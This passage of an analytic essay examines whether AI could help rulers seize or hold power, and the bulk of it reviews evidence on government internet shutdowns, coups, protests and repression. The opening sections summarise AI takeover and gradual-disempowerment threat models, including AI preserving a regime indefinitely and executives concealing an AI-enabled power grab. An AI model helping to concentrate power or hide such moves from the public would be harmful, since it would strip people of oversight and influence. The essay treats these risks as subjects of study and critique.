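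*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which AI gradually takes over human work and thinking in the economy, culture and government. People lose influence through votes, purchases and being needed, without any plotters or abrupt takeover. The paper shares Forethought's premise that people have power partly because institutions can't run without them. But information control isn't essential to this scenario, because workers can become unnecessary without anyone hiding anything.

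Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more concerned with governments that already hold power. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists four tools that autocracies could use against their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. Surveillance and propaganda are both forms of information control. In a passage that Truex quotes, Amodei argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. Because his company builds some of the most capable AI, he has unusual knowledge of the technology and also an interest in how governments respond to it.

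Other writers ask how long such a government could last. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes have so far ended through outside force, internal resistance or a gradual change in their own values, though North Korea's has yet to end. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that technology could make it impossible to organise resistance, and that AI systems, which don't die, could preserve a regime's aims indefinitely. The organisation doesn't think this is likely. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, also from 80,000 Hours, puts the chance at much less than 1% and mentions estimates as high as 5%. These are personal judgements, and they are hard to narrow using historical evidence because no past regime had this technology.

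### What critics dispute

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI can't give rulers reliable knowledge of who threatens them. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99% of the time about threats and non-threats alike. It will probably catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alert in a thousand will be genuine. Making the system less sensitive reduces the false alarms but misses more real threats.

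Two other problems make this worse. People who know what the system looks for avoid it by switching to coded language or leaving their phones at home, and officials feed the system whatever figures make them look competent. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned some bank customers' covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that such grievances contributed to the nationwide protests that November, after which the government abandoned most of its covid restrictions.

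The claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic is too strong, because better AI could lower the error rate. At 99.99% accuracy, the same system would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough for the police to check by hand. That accuracy may be impossible to reach when people are trying to fool the system, but this is a different argument from the one about rare events.

False alarms don't necessarily hurt a ruler either. Pan argues that Chinese officials already tolerate many of them to avoid missing anyone, and that the covid restrictions caused a backlash because they disrupted daily life for much of the population. She isn't sure there would be a backlash if the errors affected only a small minority. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship and took part in the same interview, adds that more accurate surveillance might cause less anger and so be stronger.

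The critique is also weaker when applied to a coup than to settled rule. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people in controlled settings, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers. Plotters mostly need to keep track of generals, ministers and party leaders who could organise resistance. They already know who these people are, so they don't have to find ten unknown dissidents in a million people.

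The critics have a stronger case about enforcement. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but they did not stop the mass protests of January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which involved live ammunition and foreign militias and may have killed more than 30,000 people. In an October 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy, Lian argues that surveillance is different from enforcement, and that a regime's enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey.

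Forethought also thinks that a ruler's dependence on people is an important limit on power, but the two sides differ over how much of that dependence AI will remove. Surveillance software replaces informers and analysts, but somebody still has to make the arrests. Forethought argues that robots will eventually do that too. If capable robots arrive much later than capable software, rulers could spend a long time knowing far more about their opponents but depending on the police as much as before.

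Roberts and Pan doubt that AI favours either rulers or citizens by nature. Social media once looked liberating, but governments learned to use it for repression. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the idea that AI disproportionately benefits autocracies. Pan points out that a regime renting its AI from abroad could lose it whenever the supplying company or government cut off access, which would be a risk for anyone planning to replace an army with AI.

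Roberts and Pan share one of Forethought's worries. People increasingly get answers from a handful of AI models, much as they once got news from a handful of television channels, and Roberts thinks this makes control easier. China can block ChatGPT and supervise the domestic models that most people then use. She thinks competition between companies may reverse this trend. Pan notes that many Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download and modify them to get around some of the built-in censorship.

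The organizations that published these scenarios also raise some of the most important doubts about them. Forethought expects that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, that armies will be cautious about autonomous weapons, and that early safeguards could greatly reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours lists reasons power might stay distributed: AI may turn out less capable than expected, no developer may get far ahead of the others, and existing institutions may respond in time. People who want power may also hesitate to stake a coup on AI that could turn on them.

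### Claims that history can test

Nobody can yet test what a robot army would do, but three claims behind these scenarios concern the present and the past.

A new ruler needs to control information to consolidate power. The Apex scenario depends heavily on something similar, because its executives succeed by keeping everyone else from understanding what is happening. Forethought's robot army scenario hardly depends on it. If new rulers do need this control, those who fail to control what people learn and say should lose power more often in the months after a seizure than equally well-armed rulers who succeed. Cases where rulers consolidated power while the press and the internet stayed open would be evidence against the claim.

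A shortage of people now limits information control. Roberts partly supports this. She says that before AI, governments struggled to recruit, train and monitor enough people for surveillance, and that people did most censorship. But some forms of control need very few people, such as the Ugandan regulator's shutdown order. If most control works like that, AI would replace few people and change less than the scenarios suggest.

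Forethought describes human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. If that is right, engineers, broadcasters or soldiers should often have refused orders when coups and shutdowns failed. If those attempts failed instead because of rival armed forces, lost revenue, or equipment that the ruler couldn't reach, then replacing those people with obedient machines would leave much of the defence against seizures of power in place.

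## When do governments shut down the internet?

Governments shut down the internet mostly during wars, protests, elections and school exams, and only occasionally during coups. Counts of shutdowns differ widely. Rosson and Anthonio, for Access Now, count 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* gives a total of 916 in 61 countries over those seven years, based on Pulse, a record kept by the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. Access Now's total for three years, 906, is almost as high as Pulse's for seven.

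### How the two datasets are built

Both organisations define a shutdown in the same way, but they differ over what to include and how to divide it up.

| | Access Now | Pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest event | One hour | No stated minimum |
| Platform blocks | Any platform for two-way communication | Only national blocks of a country's ten most popular web services |
| Blocks that last for years | A new entry every year | One entry |
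| Airstrikes and cyberattacks that cut connections | Included if deliberate | Excluded as malicious activity |
| Evidence | Must identify a cause and who was responsible | Graded as acknowledged, confirmed or unconfirmed |

Access Now mostly counts decisions to shut down the internet rather than individual cuts. Under its *keepiton data methodology*, daily cuts scheduled for a whole exam season count as one entry, but several snap decisions during a wave of protests are counted separately. Iraq's six exam entries for 2025 cover 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in Iraqi Kurdistan. This probably explains why Access Now lists 11 exam shutdowns for the year and Pulse lists 59.

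Access Now's counting rules also affect the trend in shutdowns. It recorded 58 platform blocks in 2023, 77 in 2024 and 94 in 2025. If each block is one entry in the total, all other shutdowns fell from 231 in 2023 to 219 in 2025. Some of the growth in blocks comes from the method, because Access Now counts old blocks again every January and has been adding ones it previously missed.

The Pulse data show a different pattern. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that protest shutdowns fell from a peak of 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024, while exam shutdowns rose from 17 to 85 over the same period. The evidence for a recent increase is therefore much better for platform blocks and exam shutdowns than for political blackouts.

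Of the shutdowns in Pulse, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% ended within 30 days. Platform blocks are the exception, with those still in force having a median age of more than 900 days. China has blocked Google, Facebook and other foreign services for as long as Pulse has kept records.

### What technical monitors add

Researchers can't rely on governments to report their own shutdowns, so both datasets draw on technical measurements. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis project (IODA) at Georgia Tech checks whether a country's networks are still announcing routes to the rest of the internet, sends test messages to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses every ten minutes, and monitors the stray traffic that reaches a large range of unused addresses.

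Different signals of a shutdown can conflict. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that monitors relying on routes alone completely missed Iran's shutdowns, because the central gateway discarded traffic but left the route announcements in place. Mobile networks are also hard for IODA to measure because many phones share one public address.

Other monitors collect different data. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of customers, can see when requests from a country fall. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) gives volunteers an app that tests whether particular sites and services open. OONI's *Myanmar* used these tests to show that social media and Wikipedia were blocked after the 2021 coup, and used IODA's data to document the nightly blackouts.

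Timing can help show that a disruption was deliberate. In *Destination Unreachable*, Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues (2023) compared 182 national shutdowns with 729 other outages. About 74% of the shutdowns began exactly on the hour in local time, while the start times of the other outages were spread about evenly across the hour. The median shutdown lasted 5.5 hours, compared with two hours for other outages, and shutdowns often recurred exactly one, two, three or four days later.

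Measurements still can't always show whether an outage was deliberate. Cameroon lost much of its connectivity on 23 October 2025, during protests over an election, while officials were still counting the votes. Two operators blamed a fault at a cable landing station. Rosson and Anthonio count the outage as a shutdown, reasoning that service returned too quickly for an ordinary fault, but a quick recovery is fairly weak evidence of a deliberate shutdown. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre treat the cause as disputed.

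### What sets shutdowns off

Armed conflict accounted for 125 of the 313 shutdowns that Access Now recorded in 2025, protests and political instability for 64, elections for 12 and exams for 11. Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. At least 107 had some other trigger, such as a religious holiday or, in Albania, a killing that led the government to ban TikTok for a year.

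Much of the conflict figure comes from Myanmar, which had 95 shutdowns in 2025. Its military government imposed 76 of them, mostly on towns and villages near the fighting. An aid worker in Tamu township said that people there run to underground shelters when their phones lose signal, because they have learned that an airstrike usually follows.

Governments rarely admit to shutdowns during protests. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments acknowledged only 33% of these cases in 2025. When they did, they usually cited national security or public safety.

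Eight of the 14 cuts to satellite internet in 2025 were in Myanmar. Armed groups there closed cafés that offered Starlink, arrested terminal owners and confiscated equipment. Some of these groups were fighting the military government and said they wanted to stop informers from helping it aim airstrikes. In Chad, the authorities cut off two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding permit fees. Rosson and Anthonio link the rise in these cuts since 2024 to the growing popularity of satellite internet in places with poor connections or frequent shutdowns, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean governments have become better at blocking satellite internet.

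### Coups

Few shutdowns accompany coups. The clearest cases are Myanmar in February 2021 and Sudan on 25 October 2021, when the military cut the internet as it removed a transitional government, according to Access Now's *internet shutdowns 2021*. The disruption in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025 was more limited. Officers ordered several radio stations off the air and told journalists to leave, while residents reported trouble reaching Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, according to Media Foundation for West Africa's *guinea bissau military takeover triggers media suspension online restrictions*.

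Nobody has a complete count of internet shutdowns during coups. Access Now has no category for them and files them under headings such as political instability. For comparison, Index on Censorship cites research by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne that found 13 coup attempts in Africa alone from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. Soldiers can also take power without a recorded shutdown, as they did in Madagascar in October 2025. Madagascar isn't among the 52 countries on Access Now's list for that year.

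Few shutdowns happen during coups, partly because coups are rare. Bischof and colleagues put the chance of a national shutdown at 0.286 on the day of a coup and about 0.001 on other days, which they describe as an increase of almost 300 times. But their data, which run from January 2018 to August 2021, include only seven coups, two of which had a shutdown on the same day. One more or one fewer shutdown would change the estimate by half. It is reasonable to conclude that a coup makes a shutdown much more likely, but the sample is too small to show how much more.

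Counting only shutdowns on the day of a coup also misses most of those that follow. Myanmar's military imposed nearly a quarter of the world's recorded shutdowns in 2025, more than four years after its coup. This fits the idea that new rulers want to control information while they consolidate power. But by 2025 the military was also fighting a civil war, and a government that had come to power lawfully might have cut off the same towns.

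### Which governments do it

Autocracies are mainly the ones that impose national shutdowns. Bischof and colleagues compared countries year by year on a liberal democracy score that runs from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.151 for years with a national shutdown and 0.465 for years with neither a shutdown nor a large accidental outage. No country scored above 0.481 in a year when it imposed a national shutdown.

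Like shutdowns, accidental outages are more common in less democratic countries (where the median democracy score was 0.279), which tend to be poorer and may have more fragile networks. Political events are a better way to tell the two apart. National shutdowns occurred on 1.6% of election days and 0.9% of protest days, compared with about 0.1% of other days, while accidental outages were not significantly more common on election or protest days.

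India doesn't fit this pattern because it cuts off districts instead of the whole country. It has more shutdowns in Pulse than any other country, and it accounted for 85% of the regional blackouts in the data that Bischof and colleagues used. They left regional shutdowns out of their analysis, so their findings about regime type don't apply to those shutdowns. A democratic government may find it easier to justify cutting off one district than the whole country.

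State ownership of networks also predicts shutdowns. Among countries with state-owned providers, shutdowns were more common where those providers held a larger share of internet addresses. Accidental outages showed no such pattern, which makes poor management of state-owned networks a less likely explanation. But governments don't need to own the networks to shut them down. Uganda's private operators obeyed the regulator's shutdown order in January 2026.

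Governments that have shut down the internet once often do it again. Of the 24 countries where IODA detected a national shutdown between January 2018 and August 2021, half had at least one more in that period. A shutdown in a neighbouring country may also make one more likely. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that, among countries with no earlier shutdown in Pulse, 9.5% had their first in a year after a bordering country had one, compared with about 1% otherwise. Governments may be copying each other, but neighbours also share wars and political crises, and the comparison doesn't adjust for these.

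### From blackouts to selective access

A total blackout also stops payments, deliveries and much of the government's own work. Russia has been moving towards a system that avoids some of this disruption by letting the government choose which services stay online.

From May 2025, Russian authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet across much of the country, usually as a defence against Ukrainian drones. Rosson and Anthonio cite an investigation by the news site The Insider, which counted about 200 such shutdowns in May and June and found that 26 of the affected regions had no drone attacks. Some of the shutdowns in those regions may have followed genuine warnings, but the pattern suggests that officials used shutdowns very freely. The shutdowns also caused serious harm. For example, thousands of parents could no longer check their diabetic children's blood sugar remotely.

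In September 2025, Russia's digital ministry published a list of sites and apps that would keep working during mobile internet shutdowns. The list included the state services portal, the search company Yandex, the social network VK, large online shops and Max, a state-backed messenger made by VK's parent company. From that month, sellers also had to preinstall Max on new phones. By March 2026, Russia was blocking WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Viber and FaceTime nationwide, along with Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

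An approved list blocks every service that officials haven't allowed, including new foreign apps that would work under ordinary blocking until an official found a reason to block them. The list also gives people a practical reason to move their conversations to the messenger Max, even if they distrust it, because it may be the only one that works when the signal returns.

Russia's system still has gaps. The approved list applies only during mobile shutdowns. Each internet provider also carries out the government's blocking orders separately, and OONI's tests show that the results vary between networks.

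Iran has gone further in choosing who gets access as well as which sites they can reach. Besides the unfiltered phone lines for officials, it adopted rules on tiered access in 2025, drew up lists of permitted websites and pushed people towards domestic messaging apps.

### What the counts leave out

Selective access is hard to count. Rosson and Anthonio list 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, including three in Ukraine, but their partners report hundreds or thousands of disruptions that Access Now has yet to verify. One report they cite puts the number at nearly 12,000. Depending on how Access Now groups them, these disruptions could turn the apparent fall in blackouts since 2023 into a large rise. Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* treats a shutdown as over once traffic returns to 80% of its earlier level, even if the government is still keeping some people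 or sites offline.

Reporting is uneven between countries. India's high total partly reflects its publication rule, while Access Now believes that Myanmar's military has imposed hundreds of undocumented local shutdowns. China had only two entries in 2025 because its permanent censorship reduces the need for shutdowns and because activists there face serious danger if they report them. A low count can therefore mean either that a government leaves the internet alone or that it already has firm control.

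Counts also don't distinguish shutdowns that work from those that don't. Belarus restricted several platforms around its January 2025 election and lifted the restrictions after officials declared Alexander Lukashenko the winner. Nepal blocked 26 platforms that September, which set off mass protests, and the prime minister resigned within days of lifting the ban.

Comparing governments that shut down the internet with those that don't would be misleading too, because governments tend to order shutdowns when they are already in trouble. If rulers who cut the internet lost power more often than others, the reason might be the protests that prompted the shutdown. If they kept power more often, it might be because governments able to order a national shutdown also tend to have loyal police.

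## Do shutdowns help rulers hold on to power?

Shutdowns can reduce street protests for a few weeks, but they probably don't determine whether a ruler stays in power. The best evidence that they reduce protests comes from Myanmar, where the military was trying to consolidate power after its February 2021 coup.

### Myanmar after the coup

Opponents of the coup organised largely on Facebook. OONI found that internet providers began blocking the site three days after the army took over. Many people got round the block. Six weeks after the coup, the military ordered operators to cut off all mobile data nationwide.

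In *Technology of liberation or control?*, the economist Alexander Fertig used this order to estimate how much the internet had been helping protesters. Because the order covered the whole country, he couldn't compare places with and without a shutdown, so he compared townships by how many people had mobile internet to lose. He modelled how radio signals travel over Myanmar's terrain and counted the people in each township who lived where the signal was strong enough to carry data. He then combined these figures with more than 17 million Facebook posts and records of protests and violence from ACLED, a project that logs political conflict.

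The method, called difference-in-differences, tests whether protests changed more after the shutdown in better-connected townships than in less-connected ones. Anything that reduces protest equally everywhere, such as nationwide exhaustion, does not affect the comparison.

Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half when the shutdown began, and protests fell by about 25%. For every additional 10,000 connected people in a township, posts fell by a further 2 to 3% and protests by a further 8 to 9% over the following weeks. If that rate holds, a township with 30,000 more connected people than another would have lost roughly another quarter of its protests. Fertig found no corresponding change in armed clashes or attacks on civilians. An earlier study with a similar design, summarised in GDELT Project's *When Facebook Is the Internet*, also found no general link between social media access and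 ethnic conflict in Myanmar, with the Rohingya crisis as the one exception.

The 25% figure comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, and other things changed that week. On 14 March, the day before the shutdown, security forces killed dozens of people in Hlaingthaya, an industrial suburb of Yangon, and the military began declaring martial law in parts of the city. Even without the shutdown, the killings and martial law would have kept many people at home.

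The comparison between townships is better evidence, but it has a related weakness. The best-connected townships are mostly urban, and the military concentrated its early crackdown on the cities. Attacks on civilians did not rise more in connected townships, which eases this concern somewhat. But a count of attacks doesn't show how many people died in each one, or how many stayed indoors because of a curfew.

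Protests also fell more steeply with connectivity than Facebook posts did, which is a little odd. Perhaps protesters relied on mobile data mainly for private messages, which the Facebook data would miss. Or perhaps something besides the shutdown was reducing protest in the same towns. The shutdown probably suppressed protests, and Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, reached the same conclusion at the time. But the size of the effect is uncertain.

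### Why later shutdowns did less

The military kept imposing shutdowns, and Facebook activity still fell most in the best-connected townships. But Fertig found that these later shutdowns had no statistically significant effect on protests.

He attributes this to the military's control over what people said online. It was arresting more and more people for their posts, and its supporters filled Facebook with propaganda and threats. Political posts became a smaller share of the total, and more of them contained pro-military language. A shutdown would have disrupted little if opponents were already too frightened to discuss protests on Facebook.

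The Facebook data would look much the same if the opposition had moved its activity off Facebook rather than censored itself. During 2021 many opponents of the coup took up arms, and those who kept protesting often held brief gatherings arranged among people who knew each other. Having lived through one shutdown, they could also prepare for the next by agreeing on times and places in advance.

The lack of a statistically significant result may also be due to too little data, because an effect of the same size is harder to detect when protests are rarer. Comparing the early and late shutdowns in townships that still had similar numbers of protests would help show whether this is the explanation.

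In other countries, Fertig finds that places with more internet access have more protests if the internet there is relatively free, but he finds no correlation where it isn't. This gives his account some support, although free and unfree countries differ in many other ways. If he is right, a shutdown is most useful to a new ruler who hasn't yet built up surveillance, and becomes less useful as people learn to fear what they post.

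### The junta's control since then

Protests declined, but the military still did not gain control of Myanmar. Amnesty International's *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (2026) puts civilian deaths since the coup at more than 7,000 and says fighting continues unabated. It reports that the military has fully or partly blocked the internet in an estimated 131 townships, about 40% of the country's total. Armed groups took large areas from the military in 2023 and 2024, and the military has since retaken some of them.

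The military has also moved from total shutdowns in the first weeks to blocking social media and independent news sites, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *How the military blocked independent media during the 2025-6 elections*. The group also reports that in May 2024 the authorities stepped up arrests and fines for people who had circumvention tools on their phones. A military-backed party claims to have won the 2025–26 elections, but the regional bloc ASEAN doesn't recognise them.

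Over the longer run, better internet access in Myanmar is associated with both more political violence and stronger military control, according to a summary of the full study in IPA's *Technology of Liberation or Control?*. The link with military control may exist only because the military holds the cities, where coverage is best.

Five years after the coup, the generals were still in office, but much of the country was outside their control. The shutdown helped them far more against protesters than against armed opponents. It may have pushed some protesters to take up arms, but there is no sign of that in the weeks Fertig studied, and the army's killing of protesters is enough to explain the shift to fighting.

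### Where protests continued or grew

Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo (2020), in *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness*, studied African countries that restricted the internet or social media between January 2017 and early May 2019. Using ACLED's daily records, they found that the restrictions had no strong or clear effect on protest in either direction. Any series of demonstrations or riots already under way usually continued or intensified after the restrictions began.

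Ethiopia's government blocked social media in December 2017. The two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations were 29 November, before the block, and 19 December, in the middle of it. Algeria had some of its most frequent protests during a shutdown in 2019, shortly before President Abdelaziz Bouteflika left office.

Rydzak and colleagues examined Sudan most closely. Its government blocked social media for 68 days from December 2018, soon after protests began against President Omar al-Bashir. The block clearly disrupted internet use. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from about 56% to under 10%, and use of Google search fell to roughly half its usual level. Yet three of the four largest bursts of demonstrations happened during the block, and only 18 of the uprising's 113 days had no mass protest. The researchers give much of the credit to the Sudanese Professionals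 Association, a group of 17 unions that had run campaigns together before and could keep the protests disciplined.

Rioting nearly disappeared in Sudan while social media was blocked, but in India violence seems to increase during shutdowns. An earlier study by Rydzak, summarised by Rydzak and colleagues, found that local shutdowns there were followed by surges in violent unrest, with more riots on each successive day than during comparable unrest when the internet stayed on. A plausible reason for the difference is that the unions in Sudan could tell people to stay peaceful without using Facebook, which a crowd with no leaders can't do.

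The best-known argument that shutdowns backfire concerns Egypt. Hosni Mubarak's government cut off the internet and mobile phones in the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, argues that the shutdown dispersed the protests and made them harder to suppress. In an early version of the work, reviewed by Slee (2011), he counted eight separate protests around Cairo that day, up from one main gathering in Tahrir Square, and the police could not cover them all.

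His model resembles the cascade among ten army units, except that each person looks only at their own contacts. Suppose someone will protest once 20% of her contacts do. Only two of the 50 people she follows online are protesting, so she stays at home. After the shutdown she hears only from the eight people on her street. If both protesters are among them, the share rises to 25% and she joins. But someone with no protesters on his street, who would have joined after seeing crowds online, now stays at home. In this model, a shutdown can spread a protest, but whether it does depends on who people's neighbours are.

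Slee found the argument possible but wasn't persuaded, and there is a simpler explanation for what happened that day. The 28th was a Friday, and organisers had already called for mass protests after midday prayers. Mubarak's government probably cut the network because it expected large crowds in many places, and those crowds turned out. Dunn adds that the shutdown mostly affected people with no interest in politics and never fully cut off the most committed activists.

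A mathematical model in *The Arab Spring* (2012) suggests that the shutdown made little difference either way. In the model, people join a revolt only once it is large enough for them to notice, and the internet lowers that size. In the version fitted to Egypt, losing the internet raises the threshold from 2% of the population to 4%. That would stop a revolt involving 3% of people from growing, but not one that had already passed 4%, because by then people could see it from their windows. The percentages are assumptions chosen to match the course of events, so they can't confirm the explanation.

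### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting events instead of people. In ACLED's data, a march of 50 people and a march of 50,000 are one event each. If a shutdown splits one crowd of 80,000 into eight crowds of 10,000, the count rises eightfold although attendance is the same. Hassanpour is right that eight crowds may be harder to police, but they aren't evidence that more people protested. The Myanmar estimates have the same limitation, since turnout could have fallen by much more or much less than the 25% drop in events.

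Shutdowns also make protests harder to record. Projects like ACLED depend on journalists and local observers, who need a connection to file reports. Some of the recorded fall in Myanmar may therefore be a fall in reporting, which could well be larger where observers had relied on mobile data. Fertig found no matching fall in violent events, which counts against this explanation, but killings and battles are more likely than small marches to come to light later. In Sudan and Ethiopia, protests may have grown even though the recorded number stayed level, because some would have gone unreported.

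Reverse causation also makes the effect of shutdowns hard to measure, because governments tend to order them when they already expect trouble, as they did in the 11 African countries covered by Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in Africa* (2026). If an official cuts the internet because he expects a riot tomorrow and the riot happens, the shutdown will appear to have caused it. This is a serious problem for the Indian results. The opposite error is also possible. If a government waits until protests peak before ordering a shutdown, they will decline afterwards whatever it does, and the shutdown will appear to have caused the decline.

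Rydzak and colleagues don't claim to have established a statistical link. They chose countries where people were already protesting, and had no comparison with similar protests where the internet stayed on. Their cases show that protests often survive a shutdown, but not whether those protests would have been larger without one.

The Myanmar study handles reverse causation better, since the military did not choose the date according to conditions in each township. But because the study compares townships with one another, it cannot detect anger that the shutdown caused equally across the whole country. It could therefore find that the shutdown suppressed protest in connected places while missing a nationwide backlash.

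Timing within a wave of protest may explain some of the remaining differences. The University of Konstanz's *Dictators’ love-hate relationship with digital communication technology* reports that researchers from Konstanz and Uppsala found that internet access in autocracies makes protests less likely to start but helps them grow once they have started. If so, a ruler gains little from cutting the internet in quiet times and most from cutting it soon after the first protests. By the time crowds are as large as Egypt's were, it may be too late. Sudan fits this theory poorly, because the government acted within days and the protests went on for months. But it blocked only social media, so people could get round the block, and the unions gave them another way to organise.

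The studies suggest that a shutdown usually hinders protesters, but less so if they have organisations that existed before the protests. Ruohonen (2021), in *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests*, also found that shutdowns tend to coincide with fewer protests across countries. The evidence that shutdowns provoke street protests is weaker, mostly because unrest was already coming in the cases that seem to show this.

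### Shutdowns and state violence

Rulers may gain more from a shutdown by combining it with force. *Pulling the plug* (Gohdes, 2015) compared nationwide blackouts in the Syrian civil war with daily records of people killed by the government. Gohdes told the digital rights group EFF that killings rose immediately before and during the blackouts. To check for coincidence, she moved the date of each blackout by up to 30 days in either direction, and the pattern disappeared. Killings did not rise after the blackouts, so they don't seem to have been a response to protests that the blackouts provoked.

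Gohdes thinks the government used the blackouts as part of larger offensives, because opposition fighters relied on the internet to coordinate attacks, warn each other and locate targets. She doesn't think the blackouts caused the killing. Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* notes that the rise in killings on the day before a blackout also counts against the idea that the blackouts were mainly meant to hide atrocities.

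Leaving the internet on may also have helped the Syrian government. In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) separated targeted killings, in which the government had picked out a particular victim, from indiscriminate ones such as shelling. In early results presented by Gohdes (2014), about one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was none. She argues that access lets the state identify its opponents by spying on them. If so, a shutdown makes it harder for a ruler to find the people he is looking for. However, the government may have left the internet on mainly in areas it already controlled, where its police could arrest people without digital help, which would produce a similar pattern.

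Concealment mattered more in Iran. The government cut off the internet from 16 to 23 November 2019, during protests in which security forces shot demonstrators and bystanders. *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020) cites leaked evidence indicating that the government deliberately waited until the protests had ended before restoring access. Amnesty International took six months to identify details of 304 people killed, far more than the first published counts. Even after the internet came back, some witnesses deleted their videos for fear of arrest.

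In January 2026 the Iranian government did this on a much larger scale. The Levant Files' *Darkness and Defiance The Untold Reality Behind Iran’s Deadly Digital Blackout* (2026) describes a France 24 investigation in which witnesses said that security forces shot to kill once communications were down and entered hospitals to arrest the wounded. The investigation also used smuggled video from a Tehran morgue and satellite images of newly dug mass graves.

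These findings don't contradict Fertig's, which showed no effect on violence in Myanmar. Gohdes tests whether governments kill more people nationally around a blackout, while Fertig tests whether violence changed more in well-connected townships than in others. A crackdown that was equally severe everywhere would show up in Gohdes's figures but not in Fertig's.

Some shutdowns coincide with killings, which makes it hard to tell whether the shutdowns help rulers survive. If protests end during a week in which the government both cuts the internet and shoots thousands of people, nobody can say how much the shutdown contributed. It might have made the shooting more effective by stopping people from warning each other, or kept soldiers obedient by hiding what other units had done. But shooting on that scale might also have ended the protests with the internet on.

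### Do people blame the government?

A shutdown could still weaken a ruler if it turned the wider public against him. Strauch (2024), in *Public opinion effects of digital state repression*, tested this with surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that interviews representative samples of Africans. The interviews in each country take weeks, and internet outages sometimes happened during them, so she could compare people who happened to be interviewed before an outage with people from the affected regions interviewed after it. She expected the second group to rate their political leaders lower, but found no such drop.

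In her dissertation, *Digital Adaptation in Autocracies*, Strauch (2023) suggests that people may not realise the government caused the outage, or may think it had good reason. Both explanations are plausible. Afrobarometer's *Restricting digital media is a gamble for African leaders* reports that, in surveys of 18 countries in 2019/20, 48% of people wanted to protect unrestricted access to the internet and social media, while 36% thought the government should regulate access because online information was dividing the country.

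Strauch's evidence does not fully support her conclusion that shutdowns are a powerful tool for autocrats. Her sample included 953 respondents who had experienced an outage in the previous ten days but only 187 who had experienced one 21 to 30 days earlier, so she could easily have missed a modest or delayed effect. People in repressive countries may also hesitate to criticise their leaders to an interviewer. And a ruler can fall without any change in average opinion if a minority becomes angry enough to protest.

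Nepal's 2025 ban on social media platforms is the clearest recent example of that kind of anger. The government announced the ban publicly, so nobody could mistake it for a technical fault. Young people were already angry about corruption, and the ban gave them a shared grievance and a date to act. The announcement may have helped them coordinate, much as a broadcast helps coup plotters.

### Seven governments under pressure

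The table compares seven governments that restricted the internet during protests or a disputed election.

| Case | Restriction | Use of force | Security services | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt 2011 | Near-total internet shutdown for about five days; mobile phones also cut at first | Police killed hundreds | Police lost control of the streets; the army deployed but did not fire on the crowds | Mubarak resigned on 11 February and the army took over |
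| Sudan 2018–19 | Social media blocked for 68 days, with another attempt on the day Bashir fell | Security forces killed dozens | The army turned against the president | The army removed Bashir on 11 April |
| Bangladesh 2024 | Mobile internet cut for about ten days and broadband for about five, with another cut at the end | Up to 1,400 deaths, by a UN estimate | Police fired on crowds; the army finally declined to enforce a curfew by force | Sheikh Hasina resigned and fled on 5 August |
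| Nepal 2025 | 26 platforms blocked for several days | Police killed 19 people on the first day of mass protest | Police could not contain the crowds; the army did not fight to save the government | The prime minister resigned |
| Tanzania 2025 | Five-day shutdown around the election | A crackdown that reportedly killed hundreds | Loyal | The president stayed in office |
| Uganda 2026 | General shutdown for four days, then a long block on major platforms | Heavy deployment and some reported killings | Loyal | The president stayed in office |
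| Iran 2026 | National shutdown from 8 to 25 January | Possibly more than 30,000 deaths | Loyal | The regime survived the protests |

Several entries rely on disputed figures, especially the death tolls in Tanzania and Iran. ADF Magazine's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026) confirms that Tanzania's shutdown coincided with a crackdown on protesters, but the shutdown has made the deaths hard to count.

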